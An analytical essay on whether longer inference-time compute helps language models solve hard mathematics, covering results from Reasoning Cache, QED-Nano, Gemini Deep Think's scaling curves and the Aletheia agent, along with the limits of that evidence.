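At 100 tokens a second, 192,000 tokens take 32 minutes. The model kept gaining accuracy from long thinking on all three tests, but more slowly than o1 did on OpenAI's chart. The slopes come from a small model and from two points each, so they can't show whether the gains shrank between those points.

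*Reasoning Cache* also used RL to train the model to work from summaries. Its main curve for HMMT rises from 40 percent at 16,000 tokens to nearly 70 percent at 512,000, which would take 85 minutes. That is about 6 points per doubling, but part of the rise probably came from training, because the starting score matches the untrained model's 39.8 percent and the paper reports that the trained model beat the untrained one at every budget. The curve also flattens, since the trained model scored 66.3 percent at 192,000 tokens and gained less than 4 points over the 1.4 doublings from there to 512,000.

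QED-Nano compares even larger budgets, on proofs. It uses a scaffold, software that calls the model many times on one problem. The model writes several proofs independently, merges random groups of them into new proofs over several rounds, and then compares the results in pairs until one is left. On IMO-ProofBench, Luong and colleagues' set of 60 olympiad problems that require full proofs, the scaffold raised the score from 40.0 to 56.9 percent using about 22 times as many tokens, a gain of about 3.8 points per doubling of tokens.

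One run of this procedure uses 1.5 million tokens across 39 calls to the model. At 100 tokens a second, the calls would take more than four hours if made one after another, but many of them can run at the same time. The 39 calls could be, for example, ten first proofs, two rounds of ten merged proofs, and nine comparisons. In that case, the longest sequence of calls that must wait for one another is seven, which would take about 45 minutes if all calls were equally long. The result is therefore clearer evidence about hours of computation than about hours of thinking.

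### More time or missing ideas?

More thinking time should help when a model fails a problem because the solution is long, but if it fails because it never finds the key idea, an extra hour may only produce more of the same wrong approaches.

*Reasoning Cache* tested this on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 256 independent attempts. With summaries and 256,000 tokens per run, the same model solved 20 percent of them at least once in 16 runs. The version trained to use summaries solved nearly 35 percent. Each run had 16 stretches of thinking, so the 16 runs had 256 in total, and the total amount of thinking was probably similar to that in the 256 failed attempts.

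Some of the 20 percent may still be due to luck. A problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts on average has a 37 percent chance of failing all 256 and so entering the set. Another 256 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of solving it. Isolating the benefit of building on summaries would require comparing the 20 percent with the result of a fresh batch of independent attempts on the same problems.

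Other failures look more like missing ideas. In 2025, Google commissioned a test of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a publicly available reasoning mode that explores several lines of thought in parallel. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the model failed all ten attempts at each of two hard problems from the 2024 IMO.

One problem asks for the fewest tries that guarantee a snail can cross a grid with hidden monsters. Four of the ten responses gave the correct answer, three, but with invalid reasoning. They proposed going straight down two neighbouring columns and then tried to prove that some third route must work, without saying which. Another four responses gave 2,022. On the other problem, about an unusual kind of function, the model proved some standard properties but made no progress on the one needed for a solution. Nothing in these responses suggests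 that the model was close to a solution when it stopped.

A later model did solve the snail problem, Problem 5 of the 2024 contest. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a January 2026 version of Deep Think produced a complete solution at a compute scale of 2^8, in undefined units. The paper notes that this model's training data may have included the problem. The 2025 model's training data may have included it too. A later model can therefore find an idea that an earlier one missed in every attempt. But the later model had more training as well as a lot of compute, so this isn't evidence that the older model would have found the solution in a few more hours.

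### Google DeepMind's curves

The Deep Think curves that Feng and colleagues published in February 2026 are the best direct evidence on how much large amounts of compute help with hard mathematics. They cover the 30 problems in the Advanced half of IMO-ProofBench. IMO medallists wrote 18 of these, six are altered problems from the 2024 IMO, and six come from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

Human experts grade each proof on this test from 0 to 7, and the score is the percentage of all available points, not pass@1. Under the standard guideline, a correct proof earns 7, a nearly correct one 6, and one that makes some relevant progress 1. A correct final answer earns little without a valid argument, so guessing is almost useless. Late in 2025, Luong and colleagues listed GPT-5 at 20 percent and GPT-5 Pro at 28.6 percent. The July 2025 version of Deep Think, which had reached the gold-medal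 standard at that year's IMO, scored 65.7 percent.

These scores can't be compared directly with QED-Nano's 57 percent. Qu and colleagues describe that result as close to Gemini 3 Pro's, yet a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored only 18.6 percent on the Advanced half in the expert grading. The two evaluations must have used different problems, different grading or both.

Feng and colleagues drew the curves by varying the amount of parallel thinking. They ran the model once on each problem at each level of compute, without tools. The January 2026 version beat the July 2025 version at every level and peaked at about 90 percent. Scores rose substantially as compute grew by orders of magnitude, then levelled off.

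In *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, Luong and Mirrokni (2026) also tested the January version on FutureMath Basic, an internal Google set of PhD-level exercises. The score started at 0, reached an early peak of 30 percent, fluctuated and ended at about 38 percent. Some fluctuation is expected with a single run per problem. Google hasn't published the number of problems, but if there were 30, the standard error of a 30 percent score would be about 8 points.

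Luong and Mirrokni say the curve shows the scaling law continuing to hold beyond olympiad level. Feng and colleagues say the scores levelled off much lower than on competition problems, and they concluded that "inference-time scaling alone would not be sufficient" for research. Mathematicians who read the model's work told them that mistakes and hallucinations made it less effective at the longer reasoning that research requires. The curve rises and then flattens at 38 percent, which fits both descriptions, but only Feng and colleagues mention the flattening.

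Google responded by building Aletheia, an agent on top of Deep Think. One part writes a solution, another checks it, and a third revises it if the flaws are small. If the flaws are serious, the agent starts again. This continues until the checker approves a solution or the agent reaches a preset number of attempts. Feng and colleagues suspect that a long chain of thought can lead a model to accept its own wrong answer, which would explain why separate checking helps.

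In the first version of Feng and colleagues' paper, Aletheia scored 95.1 percent on the Advanced problems, above every Deep Think result with the same underlying model. Its score on the FutureMath Basic chart is about 46 percent. It returned solutions for fewer than 60 percent of those exercises, and more than 82 percent of the solutions it returned were correct. The researchers can't precisely control Aletheia's compute because the agent decides how long to continue, so each chart shows it as a single point, above Deep Think's scores at similar and larger amounts of compute.

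A comparison on real research problems is less convincing. Aletheia had solved 13 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open, although some turned out to have solutions in the literature. Deep Think solved eight of the 13 while using about twice as much compute per problem as Aletheia. But the researchers chose the 13 because Aletheia had solved them, so Aletheia was certain to get full marks. Deep Think might look better on a set of problems it had solved.

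### What the Deep Think charts leave out

The compute axis on these charts has no units, so readers can see that compute grew by orders of magnitude but can't convert any point into tokens, hours or dollars.

The charts also don't show how much of the compute ran in sequence. Feng and colleagues varied compute through parallel thinking, so much of the increase along the horizontal axis may have added no waiting time. The curves may therefore reflect the effect of more lines of thought better than the effect of longer ones.

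Google has published one figure for elapsed time. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems within the 4.5-hour time limit, whereas Google's 2024 systems had needed two to three days of computation. The result shows that hours of computation can produce olympiad proofs, but it is only one data point. The system also used parallel thinking and had access to a collection of good solutions and general hints about IMO problems.

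No outside group has reproduced the curves. Epoch AI tested a variant of the gold-medal model that was available only through Google's app. In Google's own evaluation, this variant scored 61 percent on the 2025 IMO, while the gold-medal systems scored 83 percent. Google also wrote the benchmarks and organised the grading of its own model. The January 2026 model's knowledge cutoff falls between the 2024 and 2025 olympiads, so it may have been trained on the originals of the six altered IMO problems and perhaps the six from the USA olympiad.

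### Why a new model moves the whole curve

The largest effect on the IMO-ProofBench chart is the gap between the two versions of Deep Think. Feng and colleagues estimate that the January 2026 version needed about one-hundredth of the compute that the July 2025 version needed to reach the same score. Six months of development therefore shifted the curve left by about the same factor as the difference between one minute of thinking and 100 minutes.

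A better model needs fewer tokens for each problem, partly because knowledge can replace reasoning. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem about sorting that Deep Think could solve by recalling a formula from a 2020 paper. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by computing small cases and guessing the pattern. Training can also raise the ceiling on accuracy by making some problems solvable that were out of reach at any token budget.

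New models' scores may also level off at higher token counts, as Ruiloba Portilla's pooled results suggest. Forecasting from an old model's curve therefore means guessing how its successors' curves will differ in position, ceiling and useful range. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, was about 5 percent at launch in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026.

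The model that does better on a short budget can even do worse on a long one. *Concise-9B* (2026) compares Qwen3.5-9B with a version trained to waste fewer tokens. On a set of hard problems with a budget of about 8,000 tokens, or a minute or two of thinking, the concise version solved 27 more problems than the original (interval 1 to 53). The two curves met at about 32,000 tokens, and the original was ahead with no cap.

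### The case for hours of thinking, and the case against

Scores on hard problems have kept rising over large increases in compute whenever researchers gave a model a workable way to use it, which is a better argument for optimism about longer thinking than extending the AIME line. A 4-billion-parameter model's scores on three tests rose between 16,000 and at least 192,000 tokens. QED-Nano gained 17 points by using about 22 times as many tokens, and Deep Think's scores rose as compute grew by orders of magnitude. Researchers used summaries and scaffolds to get past the apparent limits set by context windows and training lengths.

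Research problems provide some support too. In FirstProof, mathematicians tested AI systems on ten lemmas they had proved but not published. Aletheia's attempt at Problem 7 cost about ten times more than any problem it had worked on before. One of its two runs produced a proof that all three experts judged correct, while the other contained a critical flaw. In an earlier project, no model could at first solve a calculation in arithmetic geometry. The researchers saw clear progress as they increased compute, and the gold-medal version of Deep Think eventually found the answer, though its success was also partly due to a stronger model.

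If accuracy kept rising by about 4 points with each doubling of thinking time, which is an optimistic assumption, a model that scores 40 percent on a hard test after about three minutes would score roughly 58 percent after an hour. That gain would be useful but much smaller than the line on the o1 chart suggests.

These results leave room to doubt the forecast. The gains came from adding summaries, parallel attempts or a separate checker, so they don't show that a single chain improves for hours. The curves with enough points to show their shape also flatten. *Concise-9B* found that its models kept improving past 32,000 tokens on hard problems, but said this was because long chains had room to finish, "not because length itself is productive". On that view, extra hours help only on problems where chains need that long to finish.

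Errors are a further reason for doubt, because a longer argument has more places to go wrong. If a model makes an uncorrected fatal mistake in 1 percent of its 1,000-token steps, a 16-step chain has an 85 percent chance of avoiding one, but an hour-long chain of 360 steps has only a 3 percent chance. To keep the chance at 85 percent for an hour, the model would have to make such mistakes about 22 times less often or correct most of them. Aletheia uses a separate checker to catch errors, and its higher score at similar compute suggests that Deep Think was losing points to unnoticed errors that more thinking had not fixed.

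The two sides mostly disagree about the failures that remain at the largest budgets. Aletheia returned no solution to four of the ten FirstProof problems in either run. An optimist might expect a longer run to solve some of them, while a sceptic might think the agent lacked the ideas. Feng and colleagues report that it either stated it had found no solution or returned nothing within the time limit, but they don't give the outcome for each problem or the length of the limit.
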